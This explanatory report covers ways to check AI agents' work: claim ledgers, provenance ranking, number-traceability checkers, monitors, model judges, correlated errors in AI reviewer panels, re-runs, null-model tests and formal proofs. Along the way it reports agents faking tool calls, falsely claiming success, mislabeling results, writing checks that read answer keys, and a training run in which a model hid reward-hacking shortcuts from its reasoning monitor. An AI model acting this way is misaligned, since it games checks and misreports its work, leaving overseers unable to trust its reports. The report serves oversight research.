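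Shi and colleagues cite earlier research by Rishub Jain and colleagues, in which people relied on AI more appropriately when they saw its search results and evidence but not its verdict. Shi and colleagues also suggest asking reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the model's. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice. Cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance, but Islam and colleagues point out that people like it less than interfaces that let them move quickly. A company that chooses its review tools by user satisfaction may therefore reject the ones that work better.

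A clear layout, a plausible account of the process, a row of ticks and a fluent explanation can all make reviewers more confident without giving them more evidence about whether the conclusion is right. Listing assumptions helps by showing reviewers what to investigate, but the Microsoft results suggest that the list alone does not make them investigate it. Shi and colleagues found that large increases in the time people took often did not improve accuracy.

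### Experts with a stake in the result

Most people in these studies had little to lose by missing an error. One participant in the coding study said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check more serious work more carefully. A scientist whose name will appear on a paper, or an engineer who will have to fix the software if it breaks, has a stronger reason to look closely and usually knows the material better.

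Skill seems to help. In the coding study, beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with agents made no detectable difference. Among the programmers who judged assertions, two thirds of whom were professional developers, Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that experience or expertise in Python predicted accuracy. General programming experience may matter less than knowing what a particular piece of work is supposed to do.

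Laboratory studies may also overstate how well reviewers catch errors. Two thirds of the coding agent's solutions were faulty, as were half of the answers in the last Microsoft study, and the researchers had told participants to judge whether the agent was right. At work, errors may be rarer and deadlines tighter. The people Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed said they checked less when they were in a hurry or when the AI had been doing well.

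Professionals don't always check work properly, even when they are responsible for it. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a lawsuit in which neither the lawyer who filed citations to non-existent cases nor the trial court caught them. The court relied on those cases in an order that was later overturned on appeal. The paper also reports that peer reviewers at leading conferences accepted papers with fabricated references. These examples come from a collection of failures, so they don't show how often lawyers and scientists catch such errors.

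*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) covers three real experiments in which an expert worked with a lead agent and several sub-agents. The expert detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the sub-agents' recorded errors. Agents caught many errors themselves, so the expert did not necessarily overlook the rest. The percentages also exclude errors that everyone missed, which nobody can count. The agents often diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the expert checked whether the results made physical and scientific sense. A reviewer who knows what a measurement should look like can notice an error that leaves no trace in the code.

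## Tracing each claim to its evidence

A supervisor can require an agent to link each claim to the output, code or source behind it, and can open that link before accepting the claim. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) traces this idea to earlier work in databases and scientific computing, where the W3C PROV standard describes how to record the origin of a piece of data. Some research agents, such as Kosmos, already supply links.

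### A claim ledger

A claim ledger is a table with one row per claim. Each row gives the claim in one sentence, a link to its source and the result of the reviewer's check. The link has to identify a single run, so it should include the file and line, the command and the version of the data.

If the supervisor in the accuracy example had asked for a ledger along with the final report, three of the ledger's entries might have looked like this:

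| Claim | Link | What the reviewer finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday's model sorted 84% of the test messages correctly | Thursday's evaluation log | 4,368 correct out of 5,200 | Supported |
| The repaired model sorts 91% of Thursday's test messages correctly | Evaluation log from after the repair | 91% of 4,000 messages, from Monday's test file | Number from a different run |
| Removing duplicates lowered accuracy from 91% to 84% | Monday's and Thursday's logs, and the change log | Correct percentages and dates, but different test files | Numbers right, cause not shown |

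The reviewer can check the 84% in a minute by confirming that the log belongs to Thursday's model and test file, then dividing 4,368 by 5,200.

The claim about the repaired model is easier to misjudge, because a reviewer who searches the log for "91%" will find that figure. The reviewer will notice the mistake only by comparing the test file in the log with the one in the claim. The agent never scored the repaired model on Thursday's messages, so no log could support the claim as written.

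Every number and link in the claim about duplicates is correct, so to reject the claim, the reviewer has to ask what else changed between Monday and Thursday. The reviewer can infer a possible answer from the two message counts, and the agent should then rewrite the entry as "accuracy fell after the removal of duplicates; cause not tested".

Writing a ledger also forces the agent to separate claims that share a sentence. "Removing duplicates caused the problem and restoring the data fixed it" contains two claims, and a reviewer who saw only one link beside it would not know which claim the link supports.

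### Which records count as evidence

A link to the agent's own notes gives the reader only the agent's account of the run. A run's records differ in what they can establish, and the table lists them from strongest to weakest evidence.

| Record | What it can establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| System state and raw outputs | What a file, database or service contains, or what a program printed | The program may have a bug, the output may be old, or the agent may have written the file itself |
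| Tool calls | What the agent tried to do | The action may have failed |
| Written reasoning | Which explanations the agent considered | It may omit a step that mattered |
| Summaries, notes and reports | What the agent claims | They may drop doubts and add inferences |

In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a similar ranking when labelling agents' traces. Under their rules, a tool call without a confirmed result proves only that the agent attempted the action, and a claim that the action was completed requires a successful result from the tool. For instance, the agent that built a website in the wrong folder had issued a command to enter the right one, but the command failed.

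Alfaqeeh and colleagues accept only result files, such as logs and data tables, as evidence for a number in a paper. They exclude the agent's code, notes and prose. While developing a program to check papers, they found that it was also searching rendered copies of the papers, so it could have counted a number's appearance in a paper as evidence for that number.

Even raw outputs can mislead. Agents have faked tool calls and saved invented documents under the names of real ones, so an output recorded by the harness is better evidence than a file the agent could have written. An authentic output can also be out of date. In one of Sun and colleagues' cases, a check of the connection to an outside service passed because it reused a stored response without the agent making a live request.

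Written reasoning ranks below tool calls because a model can take a shortcut without writing about it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalized the model's written reasoning for shortcuts. The shortcuts were reward hacks, ways of scoring well without doing the task as intended. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the model left 11.2% of its shortcuts unmentioned at the start of training and 36.4% at the end.

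Over the same run, features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions, but words related to hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning, so someone who monitored only the reasoning would have thought the model was improving. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to those features, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, also quotes the report's finding that the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a similar run without visible reasoning. This is evidence that the penalty caused the decline. Cheng adds that an earlier model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning.

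The run showed that training can make reasoning less complete without making behaviour better, but it was small and did not contribute to any released model, so its figures don't measure how often Gemini 4 hides shortcuts. Reading the reasoning is still worthwhile, because the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts even at the end of the run. As with final reports, a supervisor can learn more from an admitted shortcut than from the lack of an admission.

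### Real numbers from the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured how often the numbers in agents' papers come from the wrong result. They used papers from Into the Unknown, a benchmark in which agents write follow-ups to recent research, because its public release includes the agents' working files. They labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions. For each number, an annotator saw the surrounding text and the three best-matching entries from the result files, and could open other files.

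Forty-five of the numbers turned out to be settings or extraction errors. The other 211 fell into three groups.

| Label | Meaning | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Traceable | A result file gives this value for the quantity the paper describes | 158 |
| Wrong source | The value exists, but for another experiment, metric, run or statistic | 47 |
| Not found | No available file supports the value | 6 |

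Of the 53 unsupported numbers, 47 (89%) were therefore real results that the papers mislabeled. The share is 81% after weighting to represent all the numbers in the sampled papers. One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but the value came from the baseline. Another reported the result of one run as an average over three. The other six numbers had no source, but the agents may not have invented them, because an agent can compute a value without saving it.

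An obvious automatic check is to search the agent's files for each number. This found essentially all the traceable numbers but accepted 87% of the unsupported ones in one sample and 95% in the other. Large result files contain so many values that almost any number matches one of them. One agent's files contained 0.1000 in 24 places, and the closest match to the paper's claim was a configuration setting. When the researchers altered numbers slightly, 88% of the altered values still matched something in the files.

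Their own checker also compares the words around the number with the words that identify each matching entry. It gives each pair a score:

score = |C ∩ E| / √(|C ∪ E| × |C|)

C is the set of content words around the number in the paper, and E is the set of words in the entry's name or line and its file path. The numerator is the number of words they share. If C has nine words, E has four, and they share three, the score is 3 / √(10 × 9), or about 0.32.

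The checker then repeats the scoring for ten nearby values, called decoys. For 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker certifies a number if its score is at least 0.12 and no decoy scores as high. Comparing the words guards against numbers that are real but come from the wrong result, while the decoys are there for numbers that match a plausible entry by luck.

The checker certified 85 of the 211 numbers, and 78 of those 85 (92%) were traceable. But after weighting, it certified only about a third of the traceable numbers, and in the sample kept back for the final test, annotators judged 19 of the 31 uncertified numbers traceable. The checker misses traceable numbers partly because long sentences lower the score. If the sentence in the example above had 25 content words, the same three shared words would give a score of 3 / √(26 × 25), or 0.118, just below the threshold. A person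 should therefore check each uncertified number, because a supervisor who treated it as false would usually be wrong.

Given the same evidence, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 recognised more of the traceable numbers than the checker did (95%), but it also accepted 19 of the 47 numbers with the wrong source. The checker accepted seven of all 53 unsupported numbers. Of the 129 numbers that the researchers had not used to tune any method, both the model and the checker accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable.

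The labels seem fairly reliable. Two annotators agreed on 45 of the 48 numbers they both labelled. When one annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers, 5 changed, all towards "wrong source", so the study may slightly understate the problem. The study covers only one benchmark, and other kinds of report may have a different mix of errors.

One result suggests that people who open only the links behind the main findings can miss problems with other numbers. The benchmark's automated judge rated Opus 5.5's papers almost as honest as those of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the checker certified only 14% of Opus 5.5's numbers, compared with 63% of Sol's. The judge applied only two or three traceability criteria to each paper, so it probably examined headline numbers, which Opus 5.5 mostly reported correctly. Alfaqeeh and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis because they did not label enough of Opus 5.5's numbers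 to confirm it.

### Decisions missing from the ledger

A ledger covers only the claims someone thought to enter. If an agent drops incomplete records and never mentions it, there is no claim to check. Sun and colleagues built a benchmark, AgentMonBench, to test whether a monitor can find such decisions and point to the evidence for them. A monitor is a model that reads an agent's trace or artifacts to show a person what to check. The benchmark has three sets of 100 software tasks.

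SpecGAP deletes a few requirements from each task's description but leaves the code that implements them. The monitor has to find behaviour in the code that the description no longer specifies. A deleted requirement might be a rule for scoring unanswered questions, which can reverse a ranking of models.

SilentSwap changes five behaviours in the code but leaves the description as it was. For instance, the code might accept answers with a similar meaning where the description specifies an exact match. After each change, the project's existing tests had to pass, and a new test written to detect the change had to fail.

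FeedbackTrace uses real sessions between programmers and coding agents, cut off just before the user objected to something the agent had done. A monitor has to name that decision and cite one or two pieces of evidence for it. In one example, an agent's clean-up routine risks deleting data the user wanted to keep.

Sun and colleagues also propose a way to organise the evidence, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. An ordinary program builds the graph without calling a language model:

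1. It cuts the code or trace into small pieces and gives each an identifier and a location. A tool call and its result stay together as one piece.
2. It groups the pieces that belong to one activity. In code, a group contains a condition, an operation and a result. In a trace, it contains what the user asked for, what the agent did and what the agent replied.
3. It collects the groups by function or task and links those with an explicit connection, such as one function calling another.
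4. It shows the monitor the code that best matches the task description along with its immediate neighbours, or the whole trace arranged by task.

The monitor, a language model, then decides what matters. No model writes the graph, so it cannot contain inferences that a model added, as a compaction summary can, and every piece of it can be traced to the original text.

Eight models attempted the tasks with and without the graph. All scores run from 0 to 1, and the averages weight the models equally.

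| What the monitor had to do | Average without graph | Average with graph | Best model with graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the omitted requirements | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Locate the code that implements them | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Locate the changed code | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Describe the changed behaviour | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Identify the decision the user objected to | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
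| Cite at least one correct piece of evidence for it | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The graph helped monitors much more with finding changed code than with understanding the change. A few scores fell slightly. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra became a little worse at identifying the decisions users objected to.

The last row is easier to interpret than most of the other scores, which mix misses with false findings or give partial credit. It shows that even the best monitors cited none of the correct evidence in 39 of the 100 sessions. Some may have cited other evidence that would have served as well. But the instructions also told the monitors that every session contained a decision worth raising, whereas in real use, a monitor would have to determine whether there was one.

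Monitors also did worse on longer inputs, where a supervisor needs them most. Without the graph, the share of sessions with correct evidence for three of the models fell from 67% in the shortest third to 42% in the longest. The graph raised the share in the longest third to 53%.

These scores probably understate what current monitors can do. Six of the eight models ran with reasoning switched off. The other two, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, ran with low reasoning, and at least one of them had or tied for the best score in every row of the table. Stronger models have also come out since.

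Sun and colleagues then added the graph to a review step in Codex and tried it on five research tasks adapted from documented problems. Codex disclosed the main issue in all five tasks with the review step, and in none without it. In one task, data meant for validation had leaked into training and raised the score, and Codex went back to the earlier result. Every task contained a known problem, so the trial doesn't measure how often the review would raise false alarms.

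### Reporting data before interpretation

A supervisor can also ask an agent to report its data first and put any explanation under a separate heading, or leave the explanation out. In the accuracy example, the note would then have read "Monday: 91% of 4,000 messages. Thursday: 84% of 5,200 messages." Later steps would have started from those figures, even after a compaction, and any reader could have seen that the test had changed.

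One researcher who uses agents to study the internals of AI models recommends this practice. The agents kept turning single findings into general rules. These rules sometimes rested on a coding error, and they could distort all the later work or close off a useful line of research. The agents also expanded experiments before anyone understood the small version. The researcher says that telling them to report only data helped a great deal with both problems. This is one person's experience without a controlled comparison, but it fits the earlier finding that people rely on AI more appropriately when they see its evidence without its conclusions.

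The drawback of this practice is that the supervisor has to interpret the results, and few people could do that for every result with four or more agents running at once. Asking for the data first and the explanation second is a reasonable compromise, since the supervisor can form a view before reading the agent's explanation and still benefit from it.

A report without interpretation can also mislead, because someone has to choose which data to include. The accuracy agent treated the message count as unimportant and might well have left it out of a data-only note too. The supervisor can reduce this risk by deciding before the run what every result must include, such as the value, the sample size, the version of the input file and the command. A script can then record these details automatically.

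### Where provenance stops

Provenance shows where a claim came from, but not whether the inference behind it is sound. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note that their checker can certify a number that came from a badly designed experiment.

In another of the Codex cases, a new optimisation method scored higher than the baseline, and both scores were real and correctly attributed. But the two methods had unequal search budgets, so the gain could not be credited to the new method alone. Links attached to the claim would normally lead to the two scores, but the problem was in the budget records.

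A ledger should therefore also link every causal claim to the conditions on both sides of the comparison. For the claim about duplicates, these would include each day's test file and message count. To find out whether the duplicates had any effect, someone would still have to run the comparison the agent skipped, changing only the training data.

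## Checks by other models, re-runs and independent tests

The comparison that the agent skipped would be a strong check because it uses almost nothing the agent produced. Whoever ran it could even take the data from the company's storage. Asking another model to read the agent's report takes much less work, but that model would start from the agent's explanation and choice of evidence, and would miss any errors in the parts it accepted without checking.

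The table orders six checks by how much they borrow from the agent, starting with the most.

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Errors that tend to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model in a fresh context | The agent's report or files, without the conversation behind them | A second opinion | Misreadings to which the model is prone, and anything missing from the files |
| Different model reads the trace | The record of the run | A verdict or a list of doubtful steps | Errors that leave no mark in the trace or that both models overlook |
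| Different model runs the code | The agent's code and data | New outputs to compare with the reported ones | Flawed data or design, and wrong interpretations of correct outputs |
| Re-analysis from raw data | The original data and the claim | A separate estimate | Faults in the data and patterns that arose by chance |
| Test against a null model | The data, the claim and a definition of chance | The share of random alternatives that do as well | A badly chosen definition of chance |
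| Formal proof checker | A formal statement and a proof | Acceptance or rejection | A statement that does not mean what its author intended |

A proof checker comes last because it verifies every step of the agent's proof, even when the agent wrote all of it. It also has the narrowest use, since a proof could not establish, for example, why accuracy fell.

### A fresh copy of the same model

A fresh copy of the model starts without the notes and reasoning that misled the first, but it has the same training, so it may well favour the same interpretation. In the accuracy example, a fresh copy would be more likely to find the error if it were given only the two evaluation logs, without the final report, and asked whether their scores were comparable.

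The same model can also give different verdicts on the same work. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) describes a University of Auckland study of nearly 14,000 AI reviews of papers from ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The most consistent model, GPT-6-Sol, gave a paper the same score in all ten attempts only 56.5% of the time. A supervisor who keeps asking until a verdict is favourable will therefore often get one. If a check wrongly passes bad work one time in five, and each attempt is independent, five attempts give a 67% chance of at least one pass. A model that gives the same verdict ten times could still be wrong every time.

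### Models that judge the trace

A different model used as a judge may avoid some of the agent's habits, but it still reads the agent's words. Laksh Advani tested such judges in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, the study that found false success in 75.8% of AppWorld failures. Most of its runs come from tau2-bench, which simulates customer service. Agents change flights, issue refunds and fix devices, and a program checks the outcome. Of 9,876 runs, 1,730 failed. The agent's closing message claimed success in 45% of failed airline runs and 48% of failed retail runs.

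The figure was only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. This may have stopped agents from making false claims, but Advani treats that as a hypothesis because only one set of tasks worked this way.

Advani measured the judges by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Each judge gives every run a score for how likely it is to be a false success. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one:

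AUROC = P(false scores higher) + ½ × P(tie)

Suppose a judge gives two false successes scores of 0.8 and 0.3, and three genuine ones scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The false success scores higher in five of the six pairs of one false and one genuine success, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, and random scoring gives 0.5 on average. A judge with an AUROC below 0.5 tends to score genuine successes higher than false ones.

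| Benchmark | What had to be told apart | Best judge | Simple classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench | False and genuine successes | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| AppWorld | False successes and admitted failures | 0.54 | 0.95 |

On tau2-bench, none of the five judge models scored above 0.65. Advani tried telling them to use a checklist, to go through the run step by step and to look only at tool outputs. Some judges also received the full task specification, which the agent had not seen. The main problem was confident closing language. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges rated runs with such language 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure, regardless of the actual outcome. The highest score came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the closing message hidden.

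The classifiers are much simpler programs that learn from labelled runs which words or sequences of tool calls tend to accompany false claims of success. On AppWorld, agents that falsely claimed success had typically looked up information repeatedly without changing anything.

The AppWorld figures are weaker evidence than they appear, because that comparison contained only failed runs. A judge that correctly recognised every run as a failure would score about 0.5, because it would not systematically rank false successes above admitted failures. The classifier's 0.95 shows that it could predict which failing agents had claimed success, but a supervisor can read that claim directly. The tau2-bench comparison is the relevant one for supervision, though its judges date from 2024 and 2025 and newer ones may do better.

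The classifier flagged 10% of the tau2-bench runs and caught 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were correct. In 1,000 runs that include 70 false successes, a person would then read 100 runs, find 50 false successes and miss 20. Advani contrasts the 72% with 13% for the best judge, but the published rates imply that about 45% of the runs in the judge's sample were false successes, compared with 7% in the classifier's. At a rate of 45%, even a perfect judge that flagged a tenth of the runs could catch only 22% of the false successes. The AUROC figures make a fairer comparison because they do not depend on how common false successes are.

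A classifier also needs examples from the same kind of work. One trained on airline tasks and tested on retail tasks, or the reverse, scored below 0.70. It needed 50 to 100 labelled runs of each kind to get back to about 0.8. A scientist with a single unusual project cannot collect those examples, unlike a company with thousands of similar support requests.

Model judges agree much more when they have something definite to look for. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), researchers planted errors in scientific papers and asked panels of three models to assess the resulting reviews. When the models had a record of the planted error and only had to decide whether a review had found it, their verdicts correlated at 0.90 to 0.93. When they had to decide whether a criticism of an unaltered paper was justified, the correlation fell to between 0.32 and 0.58. Agreement doesn't prove that the models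 are right, but disagreement means at least one is wrong. A supervisor should therefore get more consistent answers by asking a judge whether two logs name the same test file than by asking whether a report is sound.

Giving an AI reviewer more material does not necessarily help. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found that adding a paper's figures to its text slightly raised the scores AI reviewers gave and reduced the number of errors they caught. Some reviewers also described figures they had never received.

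### Several models with the same blind spot

A supervisor who doubts one judge can add others, as the physicist Matthew Schwartz did by cross-checking work among Claude, GPT and Gemini. The benefit depends on whether the judges miss different errors. Suppose three checkers each miss 30% of errors. If their misses are independent, the share that all three miss is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, or 2.7%

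Now suppose that a fifth of all errors are invisible to every one of them, perhaps because the evidence is missing from the files they all read. For each checker to miss 30% overall, it must miss 12.5% of the visible errors, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. The share that all three miss is then

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 0.202, or about 20%

| Number of checkers | Errors missed by all, if independent | Errors missed by all, if a fifth are invisible |
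|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| 8 | 0.007% | 20.0% |

When all the checkers miss the same errors, going from three checkers to eight catches almost no additional ones. Adding a single unrelated test that catches half of all errors, including half of those the checkers miss, would cut the share missed from 20% to 10%.

Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, measured how much adding models improves a panel of AI reviewers. They had up to eight models from different families review 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2025. Each model's scores agreed with those of human reviewers as well as the humans' scores agreed with one another, but all eight models combined scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers. The eight models also failed to mention 33% to 47% of the weaknesses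 that human reviewers had raised, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of the humans.

A standard formula gives a sense of what such correlation costs. If n reviewers are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, their average score is as good as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. If each model were as accurate as one human and human errors were independent, eight models worth 2.4 to 3.0 humans would have a ρ of about 0.33 to 0.24. However many such models a conference added, the panel could never be worth more than 1/ρ, or about three to four humans. Human errors are somewhat correlated too, so these figures are only rough.

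According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), models that discussed the papers by reading one another's reviews moved their ratings closer together but agreed no better with humans. Nine models also took the role of the area chair, who makes the final decision. When they read AI reviews, all nine disagreed with the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of papers, compared with 5.8% when they read human reviews. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions that discouraged conformity, but none both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

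This study uses human reviews as its standard, but human reviewers can be wrong, and the count of missed weaknesses excludes problems that only the models noticed. King and Worthington (2026) found in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that, on every measure they could construct, AI reviews were better than reviews by well-paid experts. Both results can be true, because one AI review can be better than one human review even if seven more AI reviews add little.

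Researchers disagree about why different models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* and found that on one leaderboard, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question had three equally tempting wrong answers, they would match by chance 33% of the time. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across providers.

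Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, attributes most joint failure to questions that are hard for every model. Across 27,842 questions, the typical agreement between models, adjusted for chance, was 0.498. After also adjusting for question difficulty, Zinner found a correlation close to zero. Grouping the models by which ones failed together barely matched grouping them by the company that made them.

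Zinner's explanation gives a supervisor little more reason to trust a panel. Suppose half of all errors are easy to spot, and each checker misses 5% of those and 55% of the rest. Each checker still misses 30% overall. Even if their misses are otherwise independent, three checkers together miss 8.3% of errors, about three times the 2.7% in the simple calculation. The errors they all miss are mostly the hard ones, which probably matter most. Both studies are also a reason not to count models from three companies as three independent opinions.

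### Checks that run the code

A model that runs the code can compare the agent's claims with new outputs. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes the largest trial of this so far, led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research platform alphaXiv. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies with code and data, mostly about small language models, and reviewed one another's work. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. About two thirds of the agents ran on Claude models.

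One laboratory's agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Referees that read only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. But they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions disclosed the limitation. The objection was only 1.1 times as likely for a broken draft as for a corrected one, so it hardly changed the odds that a paper was flawed.

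A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data.

| Referee's label | Criticisms run | Overturned the main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

Testing the criticisms showed which ones mattered and which only sounded serious. A supervisor who had followed up only the major criticisms would have missed 24 of the 101 that overturned a conclusion. However, the tests could not reveal flaws that no referee had suspected.

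Reading the code without running it also exposed problems. While the referees were unavailable, the journal's agent editor read the code of three waiting papers and, within 15 minutes, found a serious mismatch between the code and the claims in each. One program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. Another overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, a different agent audited its own paper, found leaked answers and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%.

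When the agents recomputed main findings from saved output files, they reproduced every claim they tested, but they were much less reliable at interpreting their numbers. Some had plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which a service returns when it receives too many requests, as a "collapse" of self-improvement. Recomputing that plot would not reveal the mistake, because the result would be the same. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that there was no effect.

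*ScientistCrew* (2026) found the same pattern after a system of several agents had checked its own papers. People audited five finished papers, some by the system and some by a single agent. They found almost no wrong numbers, and the errors that remained were claims broader than the experiment behind them. One abstract made a claim about "linear classifiers", a family of methods, when the study had run only one. On the tasks that both completed, the system and the single agent each averaged 1.5 errors per paper, although the system generated about ninety times as much text.

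A number can also be wrong without affecting a reviewer's overall verdict. *PaperAnchor* (2026) changed five numbers in each paper so that they contradicted the rest of the text. More than nine in ten AI reviews quoted at least one of the wrong values, but the scores hardly fell. Some of the AI reviewers may have repeated a number in their summary without noticing that it was wrong. Either way, a supervisor could not have learned of the error from the score. A program that recomputes each number from the data would show directly whether it is correct.

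### Testing a claim against chance

Re-running an agent's code repeats the agent's choices about which data to include and which test to use. A re-analysis starts from the original data and makes those choices afresh. It can still find a pattern that arose by chance, especially if the agent looked through thousands of possibilities before it reported one. A null model addresses this by defining what chance would produce. The analyst applies the same measurement to many random alternatives and counts how many score at least as well as the reported pattern.

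In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) tested hypotheses about radiation that were produced by Kosmos, Edison Scientific's research system. They reconstructed each analysis from public data on gene expression (how active each gene is in a cell). They then replaced the genes in Kosmos's claims with random ones, drawing 10,000 alternatives for each claim about cells and 5,000 for the claim about patients.

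| Kosmos's claim | Result of the re-analysis | Random alternatives that did at least as well | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity of five DNA-damage genes predicts how strongly cells respond to radiation through the protein p53 | Correlation of −0.40 across 4 cell lines | 75.6% | Rejected |
| Activity of the gene OGT predicts how far radiation suppresses one group of genes | Correlation of 0.23 across 16 cell lines | 34.1% | Not supported |
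| Activity of the gene CDO1 predicts how strongly radiation activates another group | Correlation of 0.70 across 16 cell lines | 0.39% | Supported |
| A 12-gene score predicts when prostate cancer returns after treatment | Concordance of 0.613 and hazard ratio of 2.46 in 248 patients | 1.66% for concordance, 37.4% for the hazard ratio | Uncertain |

The first claim did badly, but calling it "rejected" goes too far, because four cell lines are too few to support it or rule it out. Four cell lines can be ranked in 24 ways, and two of those give a perfect correlation, one positive and one negative. Even a perfect result would therefore arise by chance about 8% of the time, above the usual 5% limit. Kosmos should not have presented the claim as a discovery.

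The prostate result shows most clearly what a null model adds. Concordance, which works much like AUROC, is the chance that, of two patients, the one with the higher score relapses first. The hazard ratio measures how much the risk of relapse rises with the score. An ordinary significance test gave the hazard ratio a p-value of 0.007, but that test checks only whether the score is related to relapse at all. More than a third of random 12-gene scores had a hazard ratio at least as large, so the result gave little reason to think that Kosmos had found a special set of genes. Nusrat and Nusrat suggest that the score may partly reflect how fast cells divide, which many sets of genes would track.

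CDO1 passed, but the result is less impressive if Kosmos found the gene by searching the whole dataset. In a dataset of 20,000 genes, 0.39% is 78 genes, so such a search would turn up many correlations this strong. The result is much more surprising if Kosmos picked CDO1 from the literature before looking at the data. Nusrat and Nusrat think the literature may have guided the choice. They used the same data as Kosmos, so the natural next step would be a test on new cell lines.

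The choice of random alternatives also matters. Nusrat and Nusrat drew genes as if they were interchangeable, though they acknowledge that a null model would be more realistic if it preserved the tendency of genes that work together to rise and fall together. In the accuracy example, an analyst could delete the same number of training messages at random, retrain the model, repeat this several times and score every version on one fixed test file. If deleting the duplicates lowered the score no more than deleting random messages did, there would be no sign that the duplicates were special.

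### Formal proof

Some claims about software and mathematics allow a stricter check. The agent writes a statement in a formal language, such as that of the proof assistant Lean, and then a proof in which every step follows a fixed rule. A small program checks the steps, and the agent's confidence in its closing message has no effect on the result. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this suits language models well, because the checker rejects an invalid proof however plausible it looks, and the agent has to try again.

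Proving that software is secure used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) gives the scale in its title. No person could read that much, but nobody needs to, because a proof checker can verify the proofs.

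A person does need to read what the proofs establish. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they cover 239 test programs, which feed unusual inputs to the libraries. For any input under 64 megabytes, each program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The guarantee applies to a mathematical model of one type of chip, RISC-V, running Linux. The proof would still hold if a library returned a wrong answer without crashing, unless the test program contained an assertion about that answer.

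People therefore check mainly the statement instead of the proof, and some statements are much easier to judge than others. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, fits on one line. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to prove it, with 29,500 intermediate theorems. A mathematician can compare the final statement with Fermat's without reading any of the intermediate theorems, as long as the definitions it uses are the standard ones.

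The match is less obvious in another recent case. In November 2026, OpenAI published a paper that fixes the exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how quickly the work grows for larger matrices, at exactly 9/4. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, points out that the accompanying Lean proof covers only calculations that never divide, while the paper's theorem also allows division. A classical result by the mathematician Volker Strassen shows how to remove divisions from many such calculations with little extra computation, so the wider theorem may well follow. But the Lean proof does not include that step, and the checker could not detect that the paper claimed more.

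A proof can also pass a formal check without explaining the result to people. Mathematicians can already rely on Levent Alpöge's Lean proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, but they cannot yet learn from it why the hypothesis is true. Torres reports that they are organising a project to turn the proof into one that people can read.

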